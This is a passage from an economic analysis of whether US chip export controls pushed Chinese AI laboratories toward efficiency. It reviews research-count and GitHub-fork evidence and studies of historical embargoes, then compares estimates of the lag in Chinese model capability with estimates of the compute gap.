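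The sample also starts too late, in January 2022. That leaves only three quarters before the controls, too few to tell whether Chinese efficiency research was already growing faster. OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, less than two months after the first rule, and researchers everywhere began to fine-tune, compress and serve language models. If China had more researchers who could join in, its count would have risen faster than the American one even without the controls.

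One of the six topics, running models on small devices, can serve as a check. The AI chip rules did not restrict the processors in cameras, household devices or microcontrollers, so they should have affected this research less than research on training. Yet Jin and colleagues list it among the areas where China's emphasis grew. A shortage of chips in data centres might encourage people to run models on small devices instead, but general growth in Chinese AI research would explain the rise just as well.

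### Forks on GitHub

The other test in the paper uses GitHub, a website where programmers share code. Developers who want to modify a project often start by making their own copy, or fork. Jin and colleagues compared weekly forks in the five weeks before and after four American policy events: the CHIPS and Science Act of August 2022 and the chip controls of October 2022, October 2023 and December 2024. In the series they associate with China, forks of language-model projects rose by 0.143 per project per week, or about one additional fork per project every seven weeks. In the American series, they rose by 0.012 per project per week.

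They did not know where the developers were, so they assigned a fork to China if it happened in hour 17 of the day or earlier, and to the United States if it happened later. GitHub's public records use Coordinated Universal Time, in which the hours assigned to China run from 8 a.m. to almost 2 a.m. in Beijing. Those hours also cover the whole working day in Europe and India and the morning in New York.

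The Chinese series therefore covers 18 of the 24 hours. If forks were spread evenly across the day, the series would include three quarters of any worldwide increase. The actual share was 92%, but most of Asia and Europe is awake during those hours.

The choice of events also causes problems. The CHIPS Act mainly subsidised American chipmaking and did not cut off China's supply. Its five-week window also overlaps with the one before the October 2022 controls, so some weeks count as "after" one event and "before" the next. If the weeks are counted back from each event, the baseline for October 2022 falls almost entirely in China's National Day holiday, when many developers are away, so activity would have recovered afterwards even without new controls. DeepSeek released V3 in late December 2024, within five weeks of that month's controls, and the release would have drawn developers to language-model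 projects even without them.

Jin and colleagues partly account for such effects by also comparing language-model projects with other projects. This removes changes that affect all projects equally, such as a quiet week, but not a surge of interest specifically in language models. It also works imperfectly if the language-model projects are more active to begin with, because the same percentage change then produces a larger change in their number of forks.

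Even a perfect version of this test would provide little evidence about efficiency, because forking an open model's code shows only that somebody wants to use or change it. Jin and colleagues mainly ask whether the controls encouraged China's turn to open models, and forks are a more natural measure for that question.

### A better comparison

The simplest improvement would be to replace counts with the share of each country's AI papers that deal with efficiency. The change in China's share, minus the change in America's, would be zero in the table's second case, −5 percentage points in the third and +10 in the fourth. Starting the comparison several years earlier would show whether the two shares had moved together before the controls. Adding countries that could buy chips freely, such as Britain or South Korea, would show whether any later divergence was specific to China.

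Shares of papers would still mostly describe universities, which produce most papers. The controls make little difference to a professor with eight GPUs, who has good reason to study fine-tuning that needs little compute whether in Beijing or Chicago. The question is whether companies such as Alibaba and DeepSeek changed their research because of the controls.

Jin and colleagues already have some of the data this would require. They identified papers from 46 corporate groups, 35 American and 11 Chinese, for a separate analysis of which models companies write about. They could apply their six efficiency categories to those papers.

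Company and university research overlap, however. Xu met many doctoral students who spend a year or two in a company laboratory and publish jointly with their university. American companies also keep many of their methods secret. If they have become more secretive about efficiency than about other subjects, Chinese companies would appear to have shifted toward efficiency even if both did the same work. Patent studies that compare sanctioned firms with similar unsanctioned ones, rather than with American companies, avoid part of this problem.

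A better test would match research topics to the limits of the chips that Chinese companies could still buy. If the controls shaped research, papers on training over slow links should have become more common in China once companies had to use the H800, and the H20 should have led to more work on reducing arithmetic. Jin and colleagues include "communication-efficient training" among their search terms, but they combine it with general terms such as "training cost" and "FLOPs". Counting papers on communication-efficient training separately, as a share of all papers from Chinese companies, would come much closer to showing whether the controls changed what their engineers studied.

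## How firms responded to other export controls and embargoes

The chip controls apply to all of China, so there is no comparison group of Chinese AI laboratories with free access to chips. Earlier trade restrictions applied to some firms or products but not to similar ones. Economists have studied several of these restrictions using difference-in-differences, a statistical method that compares the change in an affected group with the change in a similar unaffected group.

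### British cotton during the American Civil War

In 1860, the American South supplied 77% of Britain's raw cotton imports and India supplied 17%. After the Civil War began in April 1861, the Union navy blockaded the southern ports, and output in the British cotton industry fell by as much as half. *Necessity Is the Mother of Invention* (Hanlon, 2015) used this shock to test Acemoglu's theory of how scarcity directs research.

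The mills turned mainly to Indian cotton, which existing machines handled badly. Its small seeds clung to the fibres, American gins cut the fibres short when removing the seeds, and the cotton reached Britain dirty and tightly compressed. This gave inventors reason to improve gins, machines for opening compressed cotton, and ways to remove dirt. Hanlon compared British patents in these three categories with patents in 19 other categories of preparation and spinning technology from 1855 to 1876.

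The three categories' share of the patents roughly tripled, from about 4–6% before the war to more than 15% during it. Patents whose owners later paid a costly renewal fee also increased, so at least some of the new ideas were valuable. Dobson & Barlow, a large machine maker that had produced no cotton gins before the war, went through four designs in four years. By 1867 the share had fallen back to 6%, although American cotton imports had not yet recovered. Perhaps inventors had solved the main problems by then.

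This is good evidence that a shortage can redirect invention quickly. But the inventors mostly worked on making the substitute usable rather than on reducing the amount of cotton needed. In a 2013 draft, Hanlon found no clear response in patents for combing machines, which wasted the most cotton, and concluded that innovation "was not directed towards economizing on cotton in general". Combing is an imperfect test, because mills could have saved cotton by combing less. Some of the new machines did waste less cotton, but the improvement was largely confined to the Indian variety.

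Acemoglu's theory predicts this result when one input can easily replace another. Estimates of the elasticity of substitution between American and Indian cotton are imprecise, but they start at about 2, well above the threshold of 1. The equivalent pair in AI would be Nvidia's chips and Huawei's. DeepSeek's work on software for Huawei's Ascend chips is therefore a closer parallel to the wartime cotton gins than sparse attention is.

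### The 2007 rule on dual-use goods

A more recent case involves Chinese firms directly. In June 2007, the Bureau of Industry and Security issued a rule requiring American exporters to have a licence for certain goods with both civilian and military uses if they knew, or should have known, that the goods were for military use in China. The bureau's draft had covered 77 categories of product, but it cut these to 59 after a review.

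*Export Controls and Innovation in Sanctioned Countries* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) compares Chinese manufacturers that had imported any of the 59 controlled products before 2007 with manufacturers that had imported only the dropped ones. The sample covers about 10,400 firms from 2000 to 2013. Relative to the comparison group, affected firms cut their imports of controlled products by 89.5% from the United States and by 55.4% from all countries, so other foreign suppliers made up only part of the loss.

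The affected firms also did more research:

- Their R&D spending rose by 49.1%.
- Their patent applications rose by 41.3%.
- The number of inventors named on their patents rose by 30.4%.
- Patent applications related to the controlled products rose by 65.1%, and those on other subjects by 41.6%.

The last pair of figures suggests that, besides trying to copy the imports they had lost, some firms may have redesigned their products to avoid needing them.

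Liu and colleagues also looked at Chinese companies that sold domestic versions of the controlled products. These suppliers' patent applications related to those products rose by 361%, but from a very low base. The increase was 0.07 applications per firm per year, or about one a year for every 14 suppliers. The tax records that identify the suppliers begin in 2014. Some companies may have become suppliers because they had already developed a replacement, which would exaggerate the effect.

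The evidence that patenting increased is stronger than the evidence that R&D spending did. When Liu and colleagues matched each affected firm with a comparison firm of similar size, growth and research record, the increases in patenting were statistically significant, but the increase in R&D spending no longer was. A third method gave effects of similar size, but few were significant, probably because it required complete records, which left a much smaller sample. The number of patent applications that the Chinese authorities later granted also increased. This counts against the idea that firms were merely filing copies of foreign inventions, because examiners should have rejected those.

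The bureau did not choose the 18 products at random. It considered each product's military usefulness first, then how much of it the United States exported and whether other countries sold it. Firms that used products with greater military use might have increased their research after 2007 even without the rule, for example if the Chinese government had begun to pay for it. The two groups showed no sign of diverging in research or patenting before the rule, but this does not rule out a government programme that started at about the same time.

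### Firms on the Entity List

The Entity List is a US government register of organisations that need a licence to receive American goods and technology. More than a thousand Chinese entities are on it, and most face a presumption that licences will be denied. Unlike the 2007 rule, which restricted particular products, being listed can cut a firm off from nearly everything it buys from the United States.

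Huawei, which was added to the list in May 2019, shows why a comparison group is needed. Its R&D spending grew about 19% a year before the listing, from 59.6 billion yuan in 2015 to 101.5 billion in 2018, and about 12% a year afterward, reaching 161.5 billion in 2022. Without the earlier figures, the increase after 2018 could look like a determined response to sanctions.

Studies with comparison groups reach different conclusions about how export controls affected firms' research. Cao, de Nicola and colleagues (2024), in *Technological Decoupling?*, a World Bank paper, found that listed firms filed fewer patents and that later patents cited theirs less. Hayakawa and Yang (2025), in *Technology Sanction and Firm R&D*, found no significant change in research spending. *The Impact of U.S. Entity List on Enterprise Innovation in China* (2025) reports that research spending and patent applications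 both rose, mostly at firms facing strong competition and high production costs. Hu, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *U.S.–China trade conflicts and R&D investment*, found that spending rose but patents changed little or not at all. Albertson, Howard and Sarzosa (2026), in *Effects of U.S. Export Controls on Chinese Firms*, examined finances instead and found that listed firms shrank.

| Study | Firms and years | Research spending | Patents | Size of the firm |
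|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cao and colleagues | Firms with patents, 2006–2021 | – | Down 9.9%, or 14.0% when weighted by citations | – |
| Hayakawa and Yang | Stock-market firms, 2015–2022 | No significant change | – | Assets down 6% |
| *The Impact of U.S. Entity List on Enterprise Innovation in China* | Stock-market firms, 2017–2022 | Up | Up | – |
| Hu and colleagues | Stock-market manufacturers, 2013–2022 | Up | Little or no change | – |
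| Albertson and colleagues | Public and private firms, 2012–2024 | – | – | Revenue down 58%, employment 33%, assets 36% |

### Why the results differ

The 2007 study and the Entity List studies probably disagree partly because the policies differed. A firm that loses access to a few imported products knows what it has to replace and can otherwise operate as before. Sales at the firms affected by the 2007 rule fell by only 3.4%. A firm that loses 58% of its revenue has much less money for research, even if it has strong reasons to do more.

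The 58% figure is based on only 149 of the 1,227 Chinese firms that Albertson and colleagues found on the list, because they lacked enough data on the rest. They required at least three years of data after the listing, so firms that closed soon afterwards are missing, which would make the losses look too small. On the other hand, their database over-represents large firms with international business, which may depend more than others on American suppliers.

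How research is measured also affects the results. Many studies divide R&D spending by a firm's total assets, and Hayakawa and Yang point out that this ratio can rise because the firm is shrinking. If a firm with assets of 100 million yuan spends 6 million on research, the ratio is 6%. If its assets fall by 6% and it spends the same amount, the ratio rises to 6.4%. This could explain some of the increases in earlier studies, but not all of them, since Hu and colleagues also found an increase in the amount spent.

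Cao and colleagues attribute the entire fall in patents to firms that had worked with American inventors before the listing. These firms later had fewer American inventors on each patent. Listed firms without such partners showed no decline, and some evidence suggests that more of them began to file patents. A listing may therefore have reduced invention by cutting firms off from people and knowledge as well as goods. The US Justice Department's China Initiative, a campaign against espionage and trade-secret theft, overlapped with the study period and may also have discouraged collaboration. Cao and colleagues controlled for industry-wide changes, but firms with American partners may have been more exposed to the campaign than others in the same industry.

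State support can hide the effect of a shortage. Hayakawa and Yang found that listed firms received about 23% more in government subsidies. Firms facing a presumption of denial got more subsidy, while those whose licences the bureau reviewed case by case built up their inventories. Where research spending did not change, state money may have offset a cut caused by the sanctions. This makes the result a poor test of whether scarcity itself encourages research. It matters less for judging the policy as a whole, because the Chinese government's response is one of the policy's consequences. The British government, by contrast, barely intervened in the cotton market during the Civil War.

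The choice of comparison firms is another source of disagreement. Hayakawa and Yang found that Washington was more likely to list productive firms with large subsidies, which might have increased their research faster than average anyway. They therefore matched each listed firm with a similar unlisted one. Matching does not fully explain the disagreement, however, because they found no significant increase in spending without it either.

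Other choices may have made an increase harder to detect. They counted every company in a listed firm's corporate group as sanctioned, which could dilute the effect, and they followed firms for only about a year after the listing, whereas the increase in research in the 2007 study grew over several years. Sanctions can also affect unlisted firms. Cao and colleagues found a small decline in patents among unlisted Chinese firms in the same technical fields, so comparing listed firms with them would understate the damage.

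Together, the Entity List studies do not support a general rule that sanctions make firms more inventive. The 2007 study is better evidence for that claim because its comparison group is firms that imported products the government had also planned to control. The controls it examines are also more like the chip controls, which restrict a type of product.

### What carries over to AI laboratories

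CSIS's *Did U.S. Semiconductor Export Controls Harm Innovation?* provides evidence about how export controls affected exporters, not how Chinese firms respond to losing supplies. It covers 30 companies in the Philadelphia Semiconductor Index that sell chips and chipmaking equipment, all from the United States or allied countries. Those affected by the October 2022 controls increased their R&D spending by 68% over two years, compared with 27% at the others. Many of the 30 companies were profiting from the AI boom.

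Even the studies of Chinese firms apply imperfectly to AI, partly because patents are a poor measure of model efficiency. Patents suited Hanlon's question because competitors could take a textile machine apart, so its inventor had good reason to patent it. A company runs its training methods inside its own data centre, so it can keep them secret, or it can publish them in a technical report, as DeepSeek did with V3. Either way, a laboratory could become far more efficient without filing a patent.

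A patent count also does not measure how much computation an invention saves. One patent might cover a method that halves training compute, while ten others cover minor changes to a user interface. Weighting patents by citations, as Cao and colleagues did, gives a better idea of their influence on later inventors, but does not measure how much computation they save.

Firms can respond to a ban by replacing the product or by using less of it. The increase in patents related to controlled products in the 2007 study could reflect either response, because the patent categories do not separate them. The results for domestic suppliers are easier to interpret, since those companies made the replacements. Cao and colleagues likewise found a modest rise in patents among Chinese firms in fields whose technology the sanctioned fields used. In AI, Huawei is the company in that position. These findings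 are therefore better evidence that controls encourage Chinese chipmakers than that they lead DeepSeek or Moonshot to train models with fewer operations.

AI laboratories also differ from most manufacturers in that the restricted product is their main research tool. A manufacturer that can no longer import an American component can usually still run experiments to find an alternative, but a chip shortage makes an AI laboratory's experiments harder to run. A 49% increase in research spending at manufacturers is therefore a poor guide to how an AI laboratory would respond.

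The damage from losing collaborators may not apply to the chip controls either. The chip rules restrict hardware and do not stop Chinese laboratories from reading American papers or downloading Meta's models. Most of the seven developers could therefore lose chips without losing the kind of contact that mattered so much in Cao and colleagues' results.

A firm can invent more without catching up. Liu and colleagues leave open whether the additional research after 2007 led to lasting technological improvement or higher productivity. The affected firms' sales and capital fell slightly relative to the comparison group, so there is no sign that the new inventions more than made up for the lost imports.

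Hanlon has a more direct measure for British cotton, the share of raw cotton that mills wasted. By a rough calculation, they wasted 22% of Indian cotton in 1862, compared with 9.6% of other cotton. By 1866–1868, waste had fallen to between 15.5% and 17.9% for Indian cotton and was still about 10% for other cotton. Better machines and methods had closed a third to just over half of the gap. This was a large improvement in a few years, but it did not replace the missing supply. Production rebounded when the war ended and cotton imports recovered.

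## Chinese capability compared with Chinese computing power

Hanlon could estimate how much cotton British mills saved. The equivalent for AI is how much capability a laboratory gets from each unit of compute. Estimating this for Chinese laboratories requires combining two uncertain figures: how far their models trail American ones and how much less compute they have.

### How far behind Chinese models are

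According to Epoch AI, every model at the frontier since 2023 has come from the United States. Up to December 2025, the best Chinese models trailed by an average of 7 months, with a range of 4 to 14. Epoch AI measures the gap with its Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks. The index estimates each benchmark's difficulty and how sharply its scores rise with capability, then finds the capability that best predicts all of a model's scores. On this scale, Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet (June 2024) scores 130 and OpenAI's GPT-5 (August 2025) scores 150.

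The lag looked shorter in early 2026 when measured in months. Epoch AI found that the best open-weight models, a group in which Chinese developers were prominent, had trailed the best closed models by an average of four months since January and were 8 points behind. Epoch AI also found that the frontier had risen by 14 points a year since September 2024, and at that rate 8 points takes about seven months. American models must have been improving faster than the trend, so a four-month lag in 2026 meant about as large a difference in capability as a seven-month lag had before.

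The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a testing body in the US Commerce Department, uses a similar method but chooses its own tests. It gives each model a capability θ and each task a difficulty δ, and assumes that the model solves the task with probability 1/(1 + e^(δ−θ)). It rescales capability so that a 400-point increase multiplies the odds of success by ten. CAISI (2026) gave DeepSeek-V4-Pro 800 points and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 1,260, which means GPT-5.5's odds of solving a given task are about 14 times as high. If V4-Pro has an even chance of solving a task, GPT-5.5 should solve it about 93% of the time. V4-Pro performed about as well as GPT-5, which put it eight months behind.

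Two months later, CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) found that Z.ai's June 2026 model was about as capable as OpenAI's GPT-5.2 from December 2025, a lag of six months. The Commerce Department, which houses CAISI, also administers the export controls, so it has a stake in these results. However, CAISI committed to its tests for the V4-Pro evaluation before seeing the scores.

Moonshot's Kimi K3, from July 2026, divided opinion more sharply. Ryan Fedasiuk of the American Enterprise Institute wrote that it had overturned the conventional wisdom of a six-to-eight-month lag, according to Flanders-China's *Moonshot AI’s Kimi K3 model reduces AI gap with U.S*. *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, by the pseudonymous blogger scaling01 (2026), showed that K3's lag varied with the index used. On an index from the testing firm Artificial Analysis that gives 58% of its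 weight to agents and short coding problems, K3 was 1.5 to 3 months behind. On a preliminary calculation with Epoch AI's index, it was 4.4 to 5.3 months behind the nearest American models and 6.1 months behind the American trend line.

K3 was even weaker at hacking. In the *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), it did not gain full control of the target program in any of 41 exploit-writing tasks, while the leading models did so in 20 on average.

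More recent estimates vary just as widely. In October 2026, China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) put the performance gap at around 3%, a record low. Such a percentage is a poor measure of how far behind Chinese models are in time, because the leading models all score close to 100% on some benchmarks. In late November, *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* (Ahmed, 2026) estimated that Chinese models may lag by up to nine months, and cited export controls, still-maturing domestic chip systems, and a crackdown on distillation.

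Six to eight months is a reasonable summary of how far Chinese models lagged American ones in broad capability in mid-2026, counting only released models. The blogger scaling01 suspected that American companies were holding back their strongest models, which would make the real lag longer.

### How much less compute they have

The compute gap varies even more, depending on whether one compares training runs, companies or countries. Epoch AI estimates the compute used in individual runs, but labels its estimates for GPT-5, xAI's Grok 4 and Alibaba's Qwen3-Max speculative. For companies, the best figures are the R&D budgets that Denain and Wu compiled.

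Estimates put US computing power at five to eight times China's. *Why America Wins*, by the AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI development, uses the lower figure. It estimates that Chinese companies spent about a quarter as much as American ones on AI chips in 2025, and that compute costs them around 60% more than it would without sanctions.

| What is compared | American and Chinese examples | Compute gap |
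|---|---|---|
| One training run | GPT-5 and Qwen3-Max | 4 |
| One training run | GPT-5 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 7 |
| One training run | GPT-5 and Kimi K2 Thinking | 16 |
| One training run | Grok 4 and Kimi K2 Thinking | 119 |
| One company's R&D spending | OpenAI and Z.ai | 23 |
| One company's R&D spending | OpenAI and MiniMax | 35 |
| The whole country | All deployed AI chips | 5 to 8 |

The company figures probably understate the gap, because OpenAI's spending is for 2024 while the figures for the Chinese companies run into 2025, when OpenAI was probably spending more. In 2025, Anthropic spent over ten times as much on compute as MiniMax and Z.ai combined, according to Epoch AI. The gap is smaller for larger Chinese companies. Alibaba plans to invest over $53 billion in AI over three years, or about $18 billion a year, compared with roughly $80 billion of AI capital spending at Microsoft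 in 2025 (Brookings).

The controls are only one cause of these gaps, and funding is another. American AI start-ups raised $285 billion in 2025, 23 times the $12.4 billion raised by Chinese ones. OpenAI's spending on R&D compute also happens to be 23 times Z.ai's. But the controls may have contributed to the difference in funding, since investors might have put more into Chinese start-ups if those companies could have bought chips freely.

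### The Exponential View estimate

The funding figures come from Azeem Azhar and Hannah Petrovic of the newsletter Exponential View. Azhar was on the laboratory tour with Lambert and Xu in spring 2026. Their article, which Huxiu published in Chinese as *中国AI，或许正在重演丰田逆袭底特律的剧本* (2026), compares Chinese laboratories with Toyota, which learned to build cars cheaply when steel and capital were scarce. It estimates that the laboratories get four to seven times as much capability from each unit of compute as a simple scaling law predicts.

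The argument has four steps:

1. The United States had about three times China's deployable AI compute in 2023 and nearly eight times by early 2026. At the end of 2025, China had roughly what the United States had possessed two years earlier.
2. If half of China's compute serves users, what remains for training matches the American level of mid-2023.
3. With the same methods, Chinese models should therefore be at least two years behind.
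4. They are actually six to eight months behind.

A short calculation reproduces the published range, though Azhar and Petrovic may have reached it another way. If US compute grew eightfold in the two years to the end of 2025, it doubled every eight months. Suppose a Chinese laboratory has the compute the United States had 24 months ago, and its model matches the American models of 8 months ago. It has then made up 16 months, which is two doublings, or a factor of 4. If half of its compute goes to serving users, it starts from the American level of 30 months ago and has made up 22 months, a factor of 6.7.

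These factors compare current Chinese methods with American methods from eight months ago, because current Chinese models match the American models of that time. But methods have improved everywhere since then. If the compute needed for a given capability halves every eight months, ordinary progress accounts for a factor of 2, and the Chinese advantage over American laboratories today is a factor of 2 to 3.4.

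The higher figure also subtracts inference from Chinese compute but not from American compute. If American companies were using half of their compute for inference by 2025 too, the adjustments cancel out and the advantage is about 2.

### A check with a tenfold gap

The same question can be asked of a single training run. Suppose that the compute used for frontier models grows 4.5-fold a year, in line with the trend up to 2024, and that the compute required for a given capability halves every eight months. Over a seven-month lag, American training compute grows by a factor of 4.5^(7/12), or 2.4, and American methods improve by a factor of 2^(7/8), or 1.8. A Chinese model that matches the American frontier of seven months ago is therefore short of today's frontier by

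2.4 × 1.8 ≈ 4.4

in effective compute. If both sides had equally good methods, a 4.4-fold gap in physical compute would produce exactly this lag. With a tenfold gap, the Chinese laboratory must be getting 10/4.4, or about 2.3 times, as much from each operation.

*Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024) estimates the halving time at eight months, with a range of roughly 5 to 14 months. The table changes one input at a time.

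| Change | Shortfall in effective compute | Compute gap | Advantage left to explain |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4.4 | 10 | 2.3 |
| Lag of 4 months | 2.3 | 10 | 4.3 |
| Lag of 9 months | 6.7 | 10 | 1.5 |
| Required compute halves every 5 months | 6.3 | 10 | 1.6 |
| Required compute halves every 14 months | 3.4 | 10 | 2.9 |
| Frontier compute grows 3-fold a year | 3.5 | 10 | 2.9 |
| Compute gap of 5 | 4.4 | 5 | 1.1 |
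| Compute gap of 23 | 4.4 | 23 | 5.2 |

All these results are above 1, so Chinese laboratories probably get somewhat more out of their compute than the largest American ones. But the advantage almost disappears if the compute gap is fivefold. The leaked DeepSeek minutes put the company 12 to 18 months behind with a twentieth of the compute. This implies that DeepSeek is 1.6 times as efficient as its American rivals if the lag is 12 months, but less than half as efficient if it is 18.

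Comparing models of similar capability avoids the assumption about how fast frontier compute grows. The first and last pairs below use Epoch AI's index, and the middle pair uses CAISI's finding that V4-Pro performs about as well as GPT-5. The last column accounts for required compute halving every eight months.

| Chinese model | American model of similar capability | Compute ratio | How much later the Chinese model came out | Advantage left to explain |
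|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 (May 2025 version) | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 8.3 | 3 months | 6.4 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | GPT-5 | 6.8 | 8 months | 3.4 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | gpt-oss-120b | 1.4 | Same month | 1.4 |

DeepSeek looks far more efficient than Anthropic was with Claude 3.7 Sonnet or OpenAI was with GPT-5, but only slightly more efficient than OpenAI was with gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model. All three Chinese models come from DeepSeek, the laboratory best known for efficiency, so the average Chinese advantage may be smaller.

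This comparison doesn't yet show whether the controls made Chinese efficiency improve faster. That would require Chinese efficiency to have risen relative to American efficiency. If the national compute gap widened from threefold to eightfold while the lag stayed near seven months, relative Chinese efficiency rose 2.7-fold, from about 0.7 to 1.8 on the assumptions above, which would support the popular explanation. But Epoch AI tentatively guesses that the overall compute gap hasn't changed much, and that this is why the capability gap hasn't either. In that case, Chinese methods improved at about the same rate as American ones. Better data on how much compute each side had in 2023 would help settle this more than another benchmark would.

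### What could account for the advantage

A 2.3-fold advantage could come from better methods invented in China, but it could also come from copied ideas, distillation, tuning to benchmarks, or chips missing from the estimates.

Tuning to benchmarks could account for much of this advantage. On the tests DeepSeek chose, V4-Pro was about as good as two-month-old American models, while CAISI estimated that it was eight months behind. Under the assumptions above, that six-month difference equals a factor of 3.6 in effective compute, which is more than the whole advantage. The difference was clearest on tests with non-public questions. V4-Pro nearly matched Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 on a public set of graduate-level science questions, scoring 90% against 91%. It scored 46% against 63% on a non-public reasoning test and 44% against 60% on CAISI's own software test.

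The lag of seven or eight months already accounts for some of the effect of training for benchmarks, because CAISI uses non-public tests, though Epoch AI's index relies heavily on public ones. American companies also train for benchmarks, so this training distorts the comparison only to the extent that Chinese companies do more of it.

Chinese companies also use smuggled chips and chips they rent abroad, which some estimates may miss. Counting any missed chips would reduce the advantage. If a laboratory had twice as much compute as the tenfold gap assumes, its advantage would fall from 2.3 to about 1.1.

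### Copying and distillation

In April 2026, Epoch AI considered whether companies with a tenth of the leaders' compute could keep up by inventing better methods, copying the leaders' methods, or training on the outputs of the leaders' models. Each approach helps these companies catch up only if it benefits them more than the leaders. Epoch AI doubts that companies with less compute invent better methods faster. The leaders also have excellent researchers, and they pay junior researchers about twice as much as DeepSeek does, adjusted for the cost of living.

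Researchers can sometimes copy a new AI system quickly. A small academic team came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's system for predicting the shapes of proteins, within seven months and with limited public information. After OpenAI released o1, the first reasoning model, several laboratories followed within months, some using several times less training compute. Epoch AI estimates that training DeepSeek-R1 took 4 × 10^24 operations and guesses that training o1 took 4 × 10^25.

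But the leaders can copy too, especially from Chinese companies that publish their methods. A company that copies still needs perhaps three months for a training run, during which the leaders make further progress. If copying saved most of the compute needed for experiments, companies further behind should spend a larger share of their R&D compute on final training runs. Denain and Wu found this pattern at MiniMax but not at Z.ai, whose share was close to OpenAI's.

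Chinese laboratories also copy each other. Azhar and Petrovic describe how latent attention spread from DeepSeek to Moonshot, Z.ai and Ant Group within about a year. This may give them an advantage over American companies that keep their methods secret. That advantage would come from openness, so a shortage of chips explains it only if the shortage made the Chinese laboratories more open.

Distillation helps the follower much more than the leader, because the leader has no stronger model to distil from. Epoch AI's evidence for the size of the benefit begins with smaller Qwen models that DeepSeek trained on R1's outputs. The gain was equivalent to increasing pre-training compute by several orders of magnitude on the mathematics benchmark MATH, but only several-fold on the science benchmark GPQA. The smallest of these models, with 1.5 billion parameters, scored 84% on MATH, compared with 97%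 for R1, but only 34% on GPQA, compared with 72% for R1. Distillation therefore transfers some skills much better than others, and a benchmark that tests a narrow skill will exaggerate its value.

Epoch AI guesses that distillation can reduce the compute needed for a broad range of abilities several-fold, but probably not tenfold. It also doubts that distillation alone can produce a good reasoning model, which usually needs large-scale training by trial and error. Still, a several-fold saving would be more than enough to account for a 2.3-fold advantage.

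Whether Chinese companies distilled American models on that scale is disputed. OpenAI told the *Financial Times* in January 2025 that it had seen some evidence of distillation by DeepSeek. In material published with its R1 paper in *Nature* later that year, DeepSeek denied copying reasoning examples from OpenAI's models but acknowledged that web pages in its training data contained many answers generated by those models.

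Anthropic accused DeepSeek, MiniMax and Moonshot of using 24,000 fraudulent accounts for more than 16 million exchanges with its Claude models, according to Axios' *Kimi K3 shocked the world. These other AI models could be next* (2026). Denain and Wu report that MiniMax accounted for over 13 million of these, which leaves about 3 million for the other two. If each exchange produced 10,000 tokens, as Lambert assumes, even 10 million exchanges would yield 100 billion tokens. DeepSeek needed only about 4 billion to distil R1 into the smaller Qwen models.

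The accusation is therefore serious for MiniMax but much less informative about DeepSeek, the company at the centre of the efficiency debate. The number of exchanges shows how much material a company could have trained on, but not how much its models improved. Anthropic also has an interest in the matter, as it has urged policymakers to tighten compute controls and disrupt distillation by Chinese laboratories.

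By September 2026, US federal agencies had accused six Chinese companies of training on American models, though analysts said that this was not the only explanation for their progress (Osmonbekov, 2026, *Chinese AI labs are tightening the gap with the US*). Traces in the models are weak evidence of such training. Z.ai's GLM-5 often identifies itself as Claude, but Denain and Wu point out that it could have learned this from AI-written text on the web. The blogger scaling01 noticed that Chinese models had improved faster than American ones on the Artificial Analysis index since about August to October 2025, and considered whether large-scale distillation began then. But the faster improvement may be because catching up is easier than leading, and scaling01 had little confidence in the estimate.

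*"How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question* (tilmanr and Schaeffer, 2026) centers on the distinction between homegrown Chinese capabilities and those derived from the United States. It singles out distillation because distillation may contribute a lot and because American companies could act against it. The distinction matters for policy as well as measurement because an advantage that depends on access to Claude would shrink if Anthropic cut off that access, whereas a homegrown technique such as latent attention would keep working.

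No one has measured these contributions separately, but even modest values could explain the whole advantage. If distillation contributed a factor of 1.5, excess tuning to benchmarks 1.3 and uncounted chips 1.2, together they would account for a factor of 2.3, leaving nothing to attribute to better Chinese methods. With a 23-fold compute gap, the same three factors would leave a 2.2-fold advantage unexplained.

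### Developers that faced no controls

If scarcity under the controls made Chinese laboratories unusually efficient, developers that could buy any chip should have improved more slowly. The most useful comparisons are with small American models and with developers that are short of money.

OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b took an estimated 4.9 × 10^24 operations to train, about half as many as V4-Pro. It scored 139.6 on Epoch AI's index, while DeepSeek-V3.1, released the same month, August 2025, scored 138.5. OpenAI, the company with the most compute, could thus train a small model about as efficiently as DeepSeek. Alibaba did better with the July 2025 version of its Qwen3-235B, which scored 145.3 with almost the same estimated compute as gpt-oss-120b.

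That Qwen model also shows how unstable such comparisons are. Its April version had scored 139.4, and Epoch AI estimates the same training compute for both versions. Updating a finished model raised its score by 6 points, equivalent to about five months of frontier progress, with little apparent extra compute. The estimate may omit some of the compute used for the update.

OpenAI and Google have released other small models that do well against Chinese flagships:

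- OpenAI's o4-mini scored 144.9 in April 2025, a level that Kimi K2 Thinking reached only in November.
- Google's Gemini 3 Flash scored 152.9 in December 2025, the same month that DeepSeek-V3.2 scored 144.6.
- GPT-5.4 mini scored 749 on CAISI's scale in spring 2026, close to V4-Pro's 800.

The training compute for these models is unknown, so their efficiency can't be calculated directly. Their makers can also distil them from their own larger models, as OpenAI does with its mini models. A Chinese company that distils Claude gets a similar benefit without paying to train the larger model.

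The apparent price advantage of Chinese models also mostly disappears when they are compared with a small American model. Azhar and Petrovic note that Claude Opus 4.6 costs 11 times as much as V4-Pro per input token and 28 times as much per output token. CAISI instead compared V4-Pro with GPT-5.4 mini on the cost of solving the same tasks. V4-Pro was cheaper on five of seven benchmarks, with results ranging from 53% cheaper to 41% more expensive.

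Efficiency also varies widely among American laboratories. Epoch AI estimates that Grok 4 took 5 × 10^26 operations to train, 7.6 times as many as GPT-5, yet it scored 147.4, compared with GPT-5's 150. The two models came out within a month of each other, and neither company faced export controls. Both compute figures are speculative, but if they are roughly right, the difference in efficiency between these two companies is larger than the 2.3-fold difference that the controls are supposed to explain.

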